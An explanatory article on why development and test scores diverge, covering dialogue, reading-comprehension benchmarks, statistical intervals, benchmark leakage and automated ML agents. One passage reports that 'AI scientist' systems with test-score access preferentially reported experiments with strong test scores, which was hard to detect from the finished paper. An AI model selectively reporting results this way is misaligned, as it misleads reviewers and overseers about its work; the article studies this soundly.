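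The number of services also limits how precisely dev scores can predict performance on new ones. The 11 test-only scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If services vary that much, the standard error is about 5 points for an average over 8 services and about 3.6 for an average over 15, regardless of how many turns each set contains. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of roughly 6 points. Losses of 2 to 7 points on unseen services, like those of SGP-DST and SGD-QA, could therefore be due entirely to which services are in which set.

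### Errors that spread to familiar services

Travel_1 does not fit this explanation. It appears in the training, development and test sets, but its score still fell by 15 points. One possible cause is that conversations often involve several services. If a system misreads the city in a flight search and then copies the wrong city into a travel request, the travel record is wrong too.

Noroozi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* that unseen services had distorted the official scores on seen services. The evaluation program counted turns about a seen service even when they followed an unseen service in the same conversation, so errors could carry over from the earlier turns. It also classed some unseen services as seen in single-service conversations. Under the original program, the baseline scored 54.7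 on seen services in the dev set and 41.6 in the test set, an apparent loss of 13 points.

Noroozi and colleagues corrected the list of services and dropped every turn that followed an unseen service. The baseline then scored 61.2 on dev and 60.1 on test. Their system, FastSGT, rose from 71.3 to 79.7 on dev and from 55.2 to 78.6 on test. Both gaps shrank to about one point. They had tuned FastSGT's settings for joint goal accuracy on the dev set, so one point is a rough estimate of what that tuning could have added to the gap.

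Even after the correction, FastSGT's score on seen services in single-service conversations fell from 88.0 on the development set to 81.6 on the test set. However, only two seen services appear in both sets, so the two scores cover mostly different services.

Noroozi and colleagues also merged all the conversations and randomly split them again into 70% training, 15% dev and 15% test. Every service now appeared in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. The baseline scored 56.07 on dev and 56.11 on test, and FastSGT scored 82.0 and 82.8. On the original split, FastSGT had scored 52.1 and 29.2.

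### What makes a new service hard

Some unseen services are much less familiar than others. Four domains in the test set (alarms, messaging, payments and trains) have no services in the training data. Balaraman and Magnini's system got individual slots right 19.8% of the time on messaging, 29.0% on payments and 32.8% on alarms, its three lowest scores. On trains it scored 73.6%, higher than on some domains it had trained on, which they attribute to the similarity between booking a train and booking a bus or flight.

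Similarity can also mislead a system. Zheng and colleagues point out that in the training data, the director is the only slot in a film service that takes a person's name. The unseen film services also have a slot for an actor, described in one as "Name of actor starring in movie" and in another as "Actors in the movie". When a user asks for films with Mike Colter, a system has to connect "with" to acting, and it helps to know who he is. Flight services are also hard, because a city mentioned earlier in the conversation could be either the origin or the destination.

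The difficulty of a domain also depends on the system. Alarms were the worst domain for GOLOMB, but CA-DST got 90.9% of turns right on the same alarm service. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the winner chose values from fixed lists about as accurately in unseen domains as in seen ones, while the other teams' accuracy dropped by at least 20%.

A few labelled conversations about a new service help with that service but much less with others. Ruan and colleagues moved 90% of the dev conversations into training and tested SGP-DST on the remainder. Its score on the "unseen" dev services, which now had training examples, rose from 69.2 to 80.6. On the unseen services in the test set, the same change raised the score only from 67.0 to 69.0, and adding all of the dev conversations gave 67.2. Only four of the 15 test services had gained training examples in this way.

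### New sources and new datasets in reading comprehension

CoQA (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2019) is a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another a series of questions about a passage. The training and dev passages come from children's stories, literature, school exams, news and Wikipedia. The test set has 100 passages from each of these sources, plus 100 each from Reddit and science texts.

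In *CoQA*, they report that one of their systems scored 66.2 F1 on the dev set and 65.1 on the test set. The test score is an average of 67.0 on the five familiar sources and 60.4 on the two new ones, weighted five to two:

(5 × 67.0 + 2 × 60.4) / 7 = 65.1

The system lost 6.6 points on unfamiliar sources, but the gap between dev and test was only 1.1 points, partly because the system did slightly better on the test set's familiar sources than it had on dev. People scored 89.4 on familiar sources and 87.4 on new ones, a loss of only 2.0 points, which suggests that most of the system's loss came from unfamiliarity and not from harder passages. Later systems almost closed the difference. A leading RoBERTa-based ensemble on the CoQA leaderboard scored 91.4 and 89.2.

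CoQA's dev set had no examples from Reddit or science, but the MRQA 2019 shared task let system builders practise on unfamiliar material. Its organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to a common format (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*). They released six for training, including SQuAD, and six others for development, and kept the last six hidden until the final evaluation. The dev sets measured how well a system transferred to new data, and the hidden sets measured whether that ability extended beyond the six datasets used for tuning.

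The best system from the ten teams averaged 72.5 F1 over the 12 datasets outside the training collection, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT baseline. This average combines the dev and hidden datasets, so it doesn't show how much a system's score dropped from one group to the other. A team that had overfitted to the six dev datasets could still have done well on half of the final score.

### Is a built-in gap a flaw?

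SGD was designed to measure how systems handle new services, which a random split can't do. FastSGT's test score of 82.8 on the re-split data measures how well it handles a fixed set of services with plenty of training conversations. Its score of 29.2 on the original test set is more relevant for an assistant that has to add new services.

Testing only on seen services would also have hidden differences between designs. On single-service dev conversations, the baseline scored 71.1 on seen services, and a basic version of SGD-QA, without extra rules for carrying values over from earlier turns, scored 73.1. On unseen services, the baseline scored 32.4 and the basic SGD-QA scored 58.8. The baseline turns each description into a fixed set of numbers before training, while SGD-QA processes the description together with the conversation. This design difference affects scores much more on unseen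 services than on seen ones.

The skill has become more useful since the challenge. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) links SGD to the Model Context Protocol, a standard AI models now use to connect to outside tools. In both, a model has to work out from written descriptions how to use a service that may be new to it.

But the dev-test gap is a poor measure of how well a system handles new services. The difference between its scores on seen and unseen services is a better one, and for SGP-DST that difference was 19 points within the dev set and 21 within the test set. The 7.8-point gap between the total scores depends mostly on how many conversations of each kind the organisers put in each set. If they had given both sets the same mix, the gap would have nearly disappeared, but the system would have been just as weak on new services.

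The mix can change a ranking as well. Ruan and colleagues' best submission finished third with 73.8, ahead of Team 8 with 73.4. It scored higher than Team 8 on unseen services (69.0 to 67.6) but lower on seen ones (88.0 to 91.1). With the dev set's mix, Team 8 would have led by 80.8 to 79.7. The order reverses once seen services make up more than about 32% of the mix. Which system is better for users depends on how often they will ask for something new, but a single total reflects only the test set's mix.

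## How can one tell which cause is at work?

On SGD the cause of a gap is fairly easy to see, because the organisers mark every service as seen or unseen. Most benchmarks have no such label, so a builder has only the scores to go on, and choosing a system by its dev score can produce the same gap as a difference between the dev and test sets. A builder who has tuned too hard needs fresh dev data, while one who faces a shift needs a system that copes with other kinds of examples.

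ROPES, a reading comprehension benchmark, has a large gap between development and test scores, and one research group ran an experiment to find the cause.

### A gap of more than fourteen points

*Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROPES, a dataset that tests whether a system can apply what it reads to a new situation. The background passages, about causes and effects, came from science textbooks and Wikipedia. Crowdworkers then invented situations and wrote questions about them.

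In one example, the background passage explains that plants evolved brightly coloured petals to attract the animals that carry their pollen. The situation describes category A flowers, which spread their pollen by wind, and category B flowers, which spread it by animals. The question is which category is more likely to have brightly coloured petals, and the answer is "category B". Lin and colleagues encouraged workers to write such questions in pairs, so a second question is which category is less likely to have them. Most questions have two sensible answers, so a system that guesses between them gets about half of those right.

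Lin and colleagues first split the data by situation, but the habits of productive writers inflated the scores. They then switched to separate writers for each set, with seven for training, two for dev and two for test.

*Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2020) compares four systems. The baseline uses RoBERTa to mark where the answer starts and ends. The multi-step system first picks out the relevant parts of the question and background, then links them to the situation. The reranker uses the same steps to choose among the baseline's three best guesses, and the ensemble combines several rerankers by voting.

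The best system scored 73.3 exact match on dev and 58.8 on test. To see whether tuning on dev caused the gap, Liu and colleagues trained on 9,824 of the training questions and used the other 1,100 to choose models. The dev set then served as a second test set.

| System | Dev, used for choosing | Dev, treated as unseen | Test | Total gap | Lost when dev is unseen | Left between dev and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
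| Baseline | 59.7 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Multi-step | 67.8 | 61.6 | 57.8 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Reranker | 71.4 | 63.4 | 57.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble | 73.3 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 6.4 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that distribution shift, not overfitting, caused the gap, because the reranker still beat the baseline by 7.2 points on the unseen dev set. That shows the improvement was real, but the lead was 11.7 points when they used the dev set to help choose the models, and 2.0 on the test set. The drop from 11.7 to 7.2 suggests overfitting, and the drop from 7.2 to 2.0 suggests distribution shift.

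The 8.1 points do not measure overfitting alone. The re-split left a tenth less training data. Ren, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation*, found that a similar baseline fell from 64.0 to 43.1 when they trained it on only about a thousand questions. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, losing a tenth lowers it by about one point. The 1,100 questions also came from the same seven writers as the training data, so they were a poor guide to which model would do well on questions from new writers.

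Another flaw has the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings by hand on the dev set and used them for all their models, so the "unseen" dev score probably still benefits from that tuning.

Luck on individual questions cannot explain a loss of eight points. With 1,688 independent questions, eight points is seven standard errors, and even the best of 1,000 equally good versions would gain only about three standard errors by luck. Either results on questions about the same passage are correlated, or the models chosen on dev really were better on its 51 passages and two writers, but not elsewhere.

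The baseline's small gap is also doubtful. When Ren and colleagues rebuilt that system, it scored 69.0 on dev and 55.2 on test, a gap of 13.8 points. The pattern in the table, where better systems have larger gaps, may depend partly on one unusually low dev score.

### What kind of answer each set wants

Liu and colleagues found the difference between the dev and test sets by running a grammatical parser over the answers. Noun phrases, such as "category B", made up 85.2% of dev answers but 47.2% of test answers. Verb phrases rose from 1.2% in dev to 17.4% in test, adjective phrases from 10.3% to 19.4% and adverb phrases from 3.3% to 10.2%. The other 5.9% of test answers were of types absent from dev. Most noun phrases come from the situation, while the other types usually come from the question, and answers from the question were rare in training.

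Their later analysis gives the ensemble's accuracy by type as 75.0 on noun phrases, 42.9 on verb phrases, 61.3 on adjective phrases and 78.6 on adverb phrases. The paper labels these as test scores, but they cannot be. Weighted by the test mix, the four types alone contribute

0.472 × 75.0 + 0.174 × 42.9 + 0.194 × 61.3 + 0.102 × 78.6 ≈ 62.8

which is more than the 58.8 the system scored on the whole test set. Weighted by the dev mix, they give 73.3, exactly the dev score. The figures are almost certainly dev accuracies under the wrong label.

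They therefore show what the change of mix alone would do. If the remaining 5.9% of answers are about as hard as the rest, the ensemble's dev accuracies predict a test score of 66.7. The change of mix would then lower the score by 6.6 points, close to the 6.4-point gap that remained when the dev set was unseen.

The agreement is partly luck. The dev set has only 21 questions with verb-phrase answers, and the ensemble got nine right, so the standard error of that accuracy is 11 points. This adds about two points of uncertainty to the predicted total. The two methods disagree for the baseline, where the mix predicts a loss of 3.4 points but the unseen dev score was only 0.8 points above the test score.

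The reranker can be right only if the baseline's three best guesses include the right answer, which happened for 97.4% of dev questions and 80.2% of test questions. Dividing the ensemble's scores by these figures shows that, when the right answer was among the three, the ensemble chose it 75.3% of the time on dev and 73.3% on test. About 13 of the 14.5 points lost between dev and test therefore come from the baseline's guesses including the right answer less often on test.

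Tuning is unlikely to have raised the 97.4% by much. Liu and colleagues made similar lists for training questions, using models trained on a third of the data that excluded those questions, and 92.0% of these lists contained the right answer. The test questions that pass the first stage may be easier, which could hide some overfitting in the second stage. Even so, the lists suggest that the shift caused more of the gap than a division into eight points and six implies.

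### An interval for the difference

Before looking for a cause, a builder should check that the gap is larger than chance would produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the 95% interval for a difference between two scores:

(D − T) ± 1.96 × √(SE_D² + SE_T²)

For the ensemble's 14.5 points, the standard errors are 1.08 on dev and 1.19 on test, so the interval runs from 11.4 to 17.6.

A confidence interval that treats the questions as independent is too narrow, because the dev questions share 51 background passages and the test questions share 171, or about 33 questions per passage on dev and 10 on test. If each passage has m questions and the results of any two of them correlate at ρ, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the questions were independent.

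| Correlation within a passage | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 11.4 to 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 9.1 to 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 24.8 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.3 to 28.7 |

The published standard errors for two other reading benchmarks, RACE-H and DROP, imply correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. The correlation for ROPES could be lower because its questions come in pairs. A system that ignores the difference between "more" and "less" gives the same answer to both questions in a pair and gets exactly one right, so the two results tend to differ.

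The total gap is therefore real under any of these assumptions, but the 6.4-point difference between the unseen dev score and the test score is less certain. With a correlation of 0.1, its interval runs from about 1 to 12 points, and with 0.5 it includes zero. The loss of 8.1 points is easier to measure because both scores come from the same dev questions, so much of the chance variation cancels if a builder compares the results question by question.

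With few passages, even an interval that allows for clustering tends to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true scores. On 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. On small clustered sets, intervals with the standard correction for clustering also contained it less than 95% of the time, while a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own difficulty came close to 95%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related mixed-effects model and suggests comparing it with the clustered formula to check whether questions are much more alike within some passages than within others.

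None of these intervals accounts for variation between writers, because two writers per set are too few to estimate it. On other datasets, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) held out one productive writer at a time and compared the score with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the differences ranged from −13.5 to +8.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the standard deviation was about 5. If writers vary as much on ROPES, two sets with two writers each would typically differ by 5 to 8 points, enough to produce the remaining 6.4 points without any tuning.

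### Re-splitting the data

Another check is to pool the data, split it again and see whether the gap remains. Ren and colleagues' baseline scored 13.8 points lower on the official ROPES test set than on the official dev set. They pooled most of the training and dev questions and split them into five parts, with no background passage appearing in more than one part. On the new split, the baseline scored 61.4 on the dev data and 64.0 on the held-out data, and their own system scored 73.0 and 72.4.

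Ordinary training and selection therefore need not produce a gap on this kind of data, which supports the shift explanation. The gap's disappearance does not rule out past overfitting, however. If builders had already shaped a system around the old dev questions, the random re-split would spread those questions across both new sets and raise both scores. A gap that survives the re-split points to choices made during the new run.

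A small gap after re-splitting also does not mean that the scores will hold on new data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks. On one task, deciding whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had changed places, BERT made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits but only 45% fewer on the new samples. Random splits can also mislead about which system is better. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new text from 0.927 to 0.930.

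Researchers disagree about which splits to use. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) describes an earlier study that found eight taggers ranked differently on random splits than on the standard one, and that recommended random splits for comparing designs. Søgaard and colleagues preferred several independent test sets or, if those were unavailable, deliberately biased splits. The choice is less important for finding the cause of a gap, because the useful information comes from comparing results on different kinds of split.

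Splitting data by a suspected cause, such as who wrote the questions, is more informative than splitting it at random. When Geva and colleagues held out questions by small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits. The model could have been unfamiliar with the writers, or their questions could have been harder. To find out which, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the examples were only harder, this should have made little difference. Instead, scores on the most productive writers' examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They barely changed on MNLI, a much larger dataset of sentence pairs. Only the organisers could run this experiment on the ROPES test set, because its answers are hidden.

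### Collecting a fresh sample

The most direct check for overfitting is to test systems on new questions that nobody could have tuned on. The leading systems showed no sign of overfitting on the rebuilt SQuAD test sets. If a new sample of questions like those in the dev set gives the old dev score, the gap comes from a difference between the dev and test sets. If the score is lower, tuning may have inflated the old one.

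But the new sample may also differ from the old one, as the new ImageNet photographs did. Recht and colleagues tried to match the original rate of agreement among crowdworkers, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* found that the matching was biased because each image's rate was a noisy measurement. Choosing images by a noisy rate favours those whose rate was too high by luck, and choosing systems by dev score has the same effect. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

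A fresh sample for ROPES would need new writers, so a lower score could reflect their habits as easily as past tuning. The builder would need at least a dozen writers to average out those habits.

### Reweighting the dev scores

The calculation with answer types is an example of reweighting. It takes very little work, but it assumes that questions of the same type are equally hard in both sets.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat this assumption as something to measure. Their method divides a drop into three parts:

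- a larger share of familiar but hard examples,
- a change in how well the system does on similar examples,
- poor results on examples that are rare or absent in the original data.

One method trains a classifier to guess whether an example came from the dev or test set, then gives the most weight to examples the classifier cannot place, because the two sets overlap enough there for a fair comparison. In ROPES, noun phrases are common in both sets, but 5.9% of test answers have no dev counterpart and belong to the part of the gap that comes from examples missing from the dev set.

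The classifier is also a quick test of whether two sets differ, though it does not show whether the difference affects scores. Søgaard and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only common words could tell the dev and test sections of a standard news corpus apart with 64% accuracy. Reweighting fails if the classifier separates the sets too well. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a classifier separated the old and new texts perfectly in the typical case. With no overlap between the two sets, the method gave almost every example the same weight, and reweighting changed nothing.

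Other methods look for the part of the data where performance fell, since a small average drop can hide a much larger one for some examples. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup with at least 5% of the examples lost more than five points. In its text example, a model that flags toxic comments was 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women. The test found that a change in the kinds of comments had hurt at least one sizeable subgroup, but found no evidence that similar comments had become harder to classify.

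All of this depends on having the right categories, and the usual ones explained little of what SQuAD systems lost on Reddit questions.

### Systems that depart from the trend

When the test scores of many systems are plotted against their development scores, most tend to lie near one line, and a system far below it deserves suspicion. The three SQuAD systems trained on the dev set stood out this way. The check works only if most builders did not misuse the dev set as the outlier's builders did.

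The slope of test scores against dev scores is also informative. From the baseline of Liu and colleagues to their ensemble, each extra dev point on ROPES came with only a quarter of a test point, compared with 0.97 on SQuAD. Overfitting could cause this, but it could also happen if the test set has many answers of types that the new design barely improves. The ensemble's dev accuracy was 15 points higher than the baseline's on noun phrases but less than one point higher on adjective phrases. Four related systems from one group are also too few to establish a trend.

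Testing a deliberately weakened system can reveal more than testing another strong one. Lin and colleagues also trained their baseline without the background passages, giving it only the situation and the question. This version scored 48.7 on dev and 53.6 on test, a rise of 4.9 points, while the full baseline's score fell by 4.3. The test questions are evidently not harder for every system. Access to the background passages added 11.0 points on dev but only 1.8 on test, so most of what the full baseline had learned to do with them did not carry over to the new writers' questions.

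## Do the gaps persist with large language models and automated tuning?

A fresh sample can expose overfitting only if the system has not been exposed to the new questions before. This condition was easy to meet for SQuAD, where most systems learned the task from a single training set. A large language model (LLM), by contrast, trains on a substantial part of the public internet, and its developers score each version on dozens of published benchmarks. AI agents now also do some of the tuning, running hundreds of experiments without a person checking each one.

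### How a public test set becomes a dev set

Many benchmarks for language models publish their test answers, so developers can score as many versions as they like on the test set and keep the best one. Used this way, the test set is effectively a dev set. Selecting the best version still raises the reported score, but no gap appears because there is no second, untouched set to compare it with.

Benchmark questions can also enter the training data, because people copy them into web pages, forums and code repositories that developers then collect to train later models. Choosing among model versions typically adds a point or two on a benchmark of a thousand questions, but memorised answers can raise a score much more.

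*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton and colleagues, 2024) found signs of both problems in benchmarks of short programming tasks. It also describes an indirect route, in which developers train on synthetic examples generated by another model that had been exposed to the benchmark. The researchers released 161 new Python problems as a clean replacement.

In the same year, researchers at Scale AI built GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability, a sign of having seen them in training, tended to lose more, which harder new questions alone would not explain.

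Some newer benchmarks let an agent tune on the final score by design. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, describe NatureBench, where an agent tries to beat the results of recent scientific papers. The agent can submit attempts for scoring as often as it likes, and it succeeds on a task if its best score at any point in the run beats the published one by a set margin. With two strong models, their agent succeeded on 21.7% and 26.7% of 40 tasks. The margin screens out small wins due to luck, but these are still dev scores as defined here, because the agent could use each score to adjust its next attempt.

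Test-set leakage can also be hidden inside automated research software. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels to check whether the systems trained on test answers, since even a system that understood the task perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on test answers. But both had access to test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the training or dev results were weak.

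Readers can hardly detect this from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had an LLM check for this and three other faults. Its yes-or-no verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance level, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### Agents that pick the wrong solution

The most detailed evidence on automated tuning comes from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives the training data and a description of the task, then writes programs that train models. It sets aside some of the training data as a dev set to score its own attempts. It then submits one solution, which the organisers score on hidden test data and compare with the human leaderboard. A high enough rank earns a bronze, silver or gold medal.

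Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared the solutions that agents chose by dev score with those they would have chosen by test score. Choosing by test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, measured how often the dev score favors the wrong solution. They compared 18,438 pairs of agent-written solutions to 26 MLE-bench tasks, after discarding pairs that were too close to call. The solution with the better dev score also had the better test score in 72.2% of pairs. An LLM that read the two programs and a description of the data, without running anything, picked the better one 61.5% of the time, so hours of computation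 improved the accuracy of the choice by only about eleven percentage points.

### Unreliable scoring or overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues had also seen agents' test results get worse as the search went on, which looks like overfitting to the dev set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the scores themselves were unreliable. In the usual setup, each agent splits the data in its own way, writes its own scoring code and reports the result. A solution can look good because its split was easy, the code that reads the score picked up the wrong number, or there was a bug. In some runs, a bug gave perfect dev scores regardless of the data, and the search made no further progress.

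To test this, they scored solutions with a separate program instead of letting the agents do it. Their protocol splits the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. The program scores every solution on the same hidden examples, and the agent sees only the score.

They ran their agent for 72 hours on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with and without this protocol, and measured its percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that it beat. Without the protocol, its rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of search did not improve it. With the protocol, its rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

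The protocol changes several things at once, so its total benefit does not show which change helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues isolated overfitting by comparing final solutions chosen by their scores on the data that had guided the search with those chosen by their scores on the untouched 10%. The results were nearly the same, and the test performance of the solutions chosen on the search data kept improving throughout the run. If the agent had been fitting quirks of the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have given better solutions. They concluded that noise in the scoring had caused most of the earlier decline, but that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

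Even with the protocol, choosing by test score would have gained about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours. Part of that gain is luck on the test set, so no builder could achieve all of it. The same is true of the 9 to 13 points that Toledo and colleagues measured.

### One long session or many separate attempts

Brilliantov and colleagues found much smaller losses with a simpler agent and a newer model. They let one coding agent work on each competition in a single 24-hour session. Averaged over 29 competitions, the agent won medals in 59.4% of runs when it chose its submission by dev score. Choosing by test score would have raised this to 62.5%.

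They compared this with four ways of splitting the same 24 hours into separate attempts of up to six hours. The table gives the average percentile for each.

| Method | Chosen by dev score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt improves the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt improves the best one so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
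| Mix of promising and little-explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The independent attempts found solutions about as good as those of the long session (71.0 against 71.2), but ended up five points behind because their dev scores were less reliable for identifying the best one.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that dev scores from independent attempts were not comparable because each attempt creates its own dev set, whereas an agent tends to reuse the same one within a session. If one attempt scores 90% on an easy dev set and another scores 88% on a hard one, the second solution may well be better. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

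The formula for the best of many runs predicts the same effect, because attempts scored on separate dev sets have no shared random error to cancel out when they are compared. If their scores would have had a correlation of 0.75 on a common dev set, giving each attempt its own dev set doubles the selection effect.

In another experiment, three agents worked in parallel on 14 competitions and could message each other. Choosing by dev score gave medals in 33.3% of runs, compared with 53.0% when choosing by test score. Large losses like those Toledo and colleagues reported can therefore still occur with a strong model.

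Brilliantov and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap for independent attempts, this time with 12 hours per competition.

| Change | Chosen by dev score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions on how to validate | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| All attempts start from the same simple solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed dev set with hidden answers | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

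None of the changes clearly improved the solutions the agent submitted, since the 95% intervals for the first column all overlap. Starting from a shared solution reduced the gap most, but mainly by making the best available solution worse, and a smaller gap is useful only if the chosen solution improves.

The fixed hidden dev set helped much less here than in the experiments of Hambardzumyan and colleagues. A likely reason is that their agent built each new solution on earlier ones, so a false score could mislead it for days. Here the attempts were independent, so a false score could affect only the final choice. In both experiments, the hidden dev set also left less data for training.

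Gaps remain even when the organisers control the scoring from the start. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, three times each, with 100 experiments per run and a test set that the agents never saw. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best), the agents improved the test score by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. The average difference between the dev and test improvements was 0.025 to 0.045, or an eighth to a third of the test improvement, depending on the agent. This average ignores the sign of each difference, so sampling error adds to it instead of cancelling out. It is therefore an upper limit on the typical inflation rather than an estimate of it.

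### Tuning on six examples

An agent can overfit badly to a small enough dev set even when the scoring has no faults. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheaper way to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A single run on one long benchmark can cost about $4,000, so they looked for a few tasks that would predict a model's score on all the tasks.

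Aggarwal and colleagues gave a coding agent the results of six AI models on 107 tasks and asked it to develop a method. Each method had to select 32 tasks and estimate a model's score on the full set from its scores on those 32. To measure the dev error, they fitted the method to five of the models, predicted the sixth model's score, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The agent saw only the resulting error and could then revise its method. A seventh model, whose results the agent never received, served as the test set.

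Over 34 candidate methods, the dev error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leaving out one model at a time keeps a single method from fitting the model it has to predict, but a series of methods can still overfit because each revision was scored on the same six models. The test result comes from a single model, so 4.00 is an imprecise estimate of the error on models in general. Still, if the search had found a method that was better beyond those six models, some of the improvement would probably have appeared on the test model too.

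### Strategies that fit into a few words

Bertran and colleagues found the opposite in similar searches. Their agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task, adjusting to the dev score after each one, and the dev and test scores stayed close on all eight datasets. The tasks ranged from predicting incomes from census records to classifying photographs and training a small language model.

Bertran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a successful strategy can be described briefly. A researcher may look at a thousand scores but usually ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as the type of network, its size and its learning rate. If another expert could rebuild the model from that list without seeing the dev set, then information about the dev examples can have reached the rebuilt model only through the list, which is too short to record the quirks of 20,000 examples.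 This view comes from Arora and Zhang (2021), who proposed judging overfitting by how much one would have to tell a referee who knows the field but has not seen the benchmark results for the referee to rebuild the model.

The mathematics takes three steps:

1. Take a model that a builder fixed before seeing the dev set of n examples. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its dev score differs from its population score by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
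2. Suppose that M different messages are possible, and that each would lead the expert to build one particular model. The probability that the dev score of any of these models is off by more than ε is at most M times as large.
3. Set this probability to a small number δ, such as 0.05, and solve for ε.

The result is

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

The limit holds for all M models at once, so it doesn't matter how anyone chose the message or how many scores they saw first. The number of messages, M, is at most V^(B+1) for messages of up to B tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of V. The table gives the limit in percentage points for δ = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

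| Longest message | 5,000 dev examples | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 tokens | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 32 tokens | 19.6 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| 64 tokens | 27.4 | 13.7 | 8.7 |

These limits are too loose to explain gaps of about a point. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. Real descriptions come from a much smaller set of sensible strings, so the true limit should be lower, but nobody has yet worked out by how much.

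### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues used three AI agents, all running the same Claude Opus model. An explorer searched for a good solution using dev scores. A compressor read the explorer's records and wrote a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer then built a model from this description and the training data, without access to the dev set or the explorer's code and records. Agents suit this experiment better than people because a new agent has no memory of the earlier search.

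They repeated this for each of the 41 times an explorer set a new best dev score. In 38 cases the reproducer's model matched the explorer's, with either length of description. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The descriptions could be very short. For one language model, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Performance held up when the description was cut to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when it no longer included details such as the batch size. With an empty description, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions did convey the later improvements.

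However, the test allowed a wide margin, since a reproducer passed if its dev score was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms. If the explorer scored 94%, a reproducer could pass with a little over 89%, so a selection effect of one or two points would not have made the reproducer fail.

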